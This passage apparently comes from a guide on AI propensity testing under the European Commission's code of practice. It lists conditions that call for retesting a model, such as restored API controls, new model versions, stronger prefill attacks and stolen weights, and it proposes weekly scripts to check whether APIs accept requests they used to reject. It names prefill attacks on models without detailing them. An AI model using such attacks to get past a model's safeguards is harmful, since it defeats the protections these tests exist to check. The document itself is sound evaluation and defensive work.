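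The European Commission's code asks developers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold, and to update their risk report if one of them occurs. A propensity test can have a similar list. The tester should repeat the affected part of the test when:

- a provider adds or restores a control, or opens it to more accounts
- a new model replaces the old one under the same name, or a default setting changes
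- the developer changes the system prompt, the client or the safeguards
- use of a control approaches the level at which the average would cross the red line
- someone publishes a much stronger prefill attack, or a serious incident involves one of the controls
- the model starts taking over conversations that other models began
- the developer plans to release the weights, or someone steals them

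In the hypothetical example, the developer could set the trigger at 3% of requests with prefill, about half the share at which the average reaches the limit. The developer would then have time to rerun the test before the model crossed the limit.

Most of these changes don't require a full retest. If a provider restores temperature, the tester can run the screening test for temperature and a few default runs to check that the model hasn't changed. If the provider removes a control, the tester may only need to recalculate the average and move the old susceptibility rate out of the current results. But a new model version requires retesting every configuration, because a setting that had little effect on the old version may matter on the new one.

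For a developer's most capable models, the code generally requires an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing else has triggered an update. That is too infrequent to catch a control that comes back by accident. A simple script could send one prefilled request and a few requests with a custom temperature every week, and alert the tester if the API starts to accept something it used to reject.
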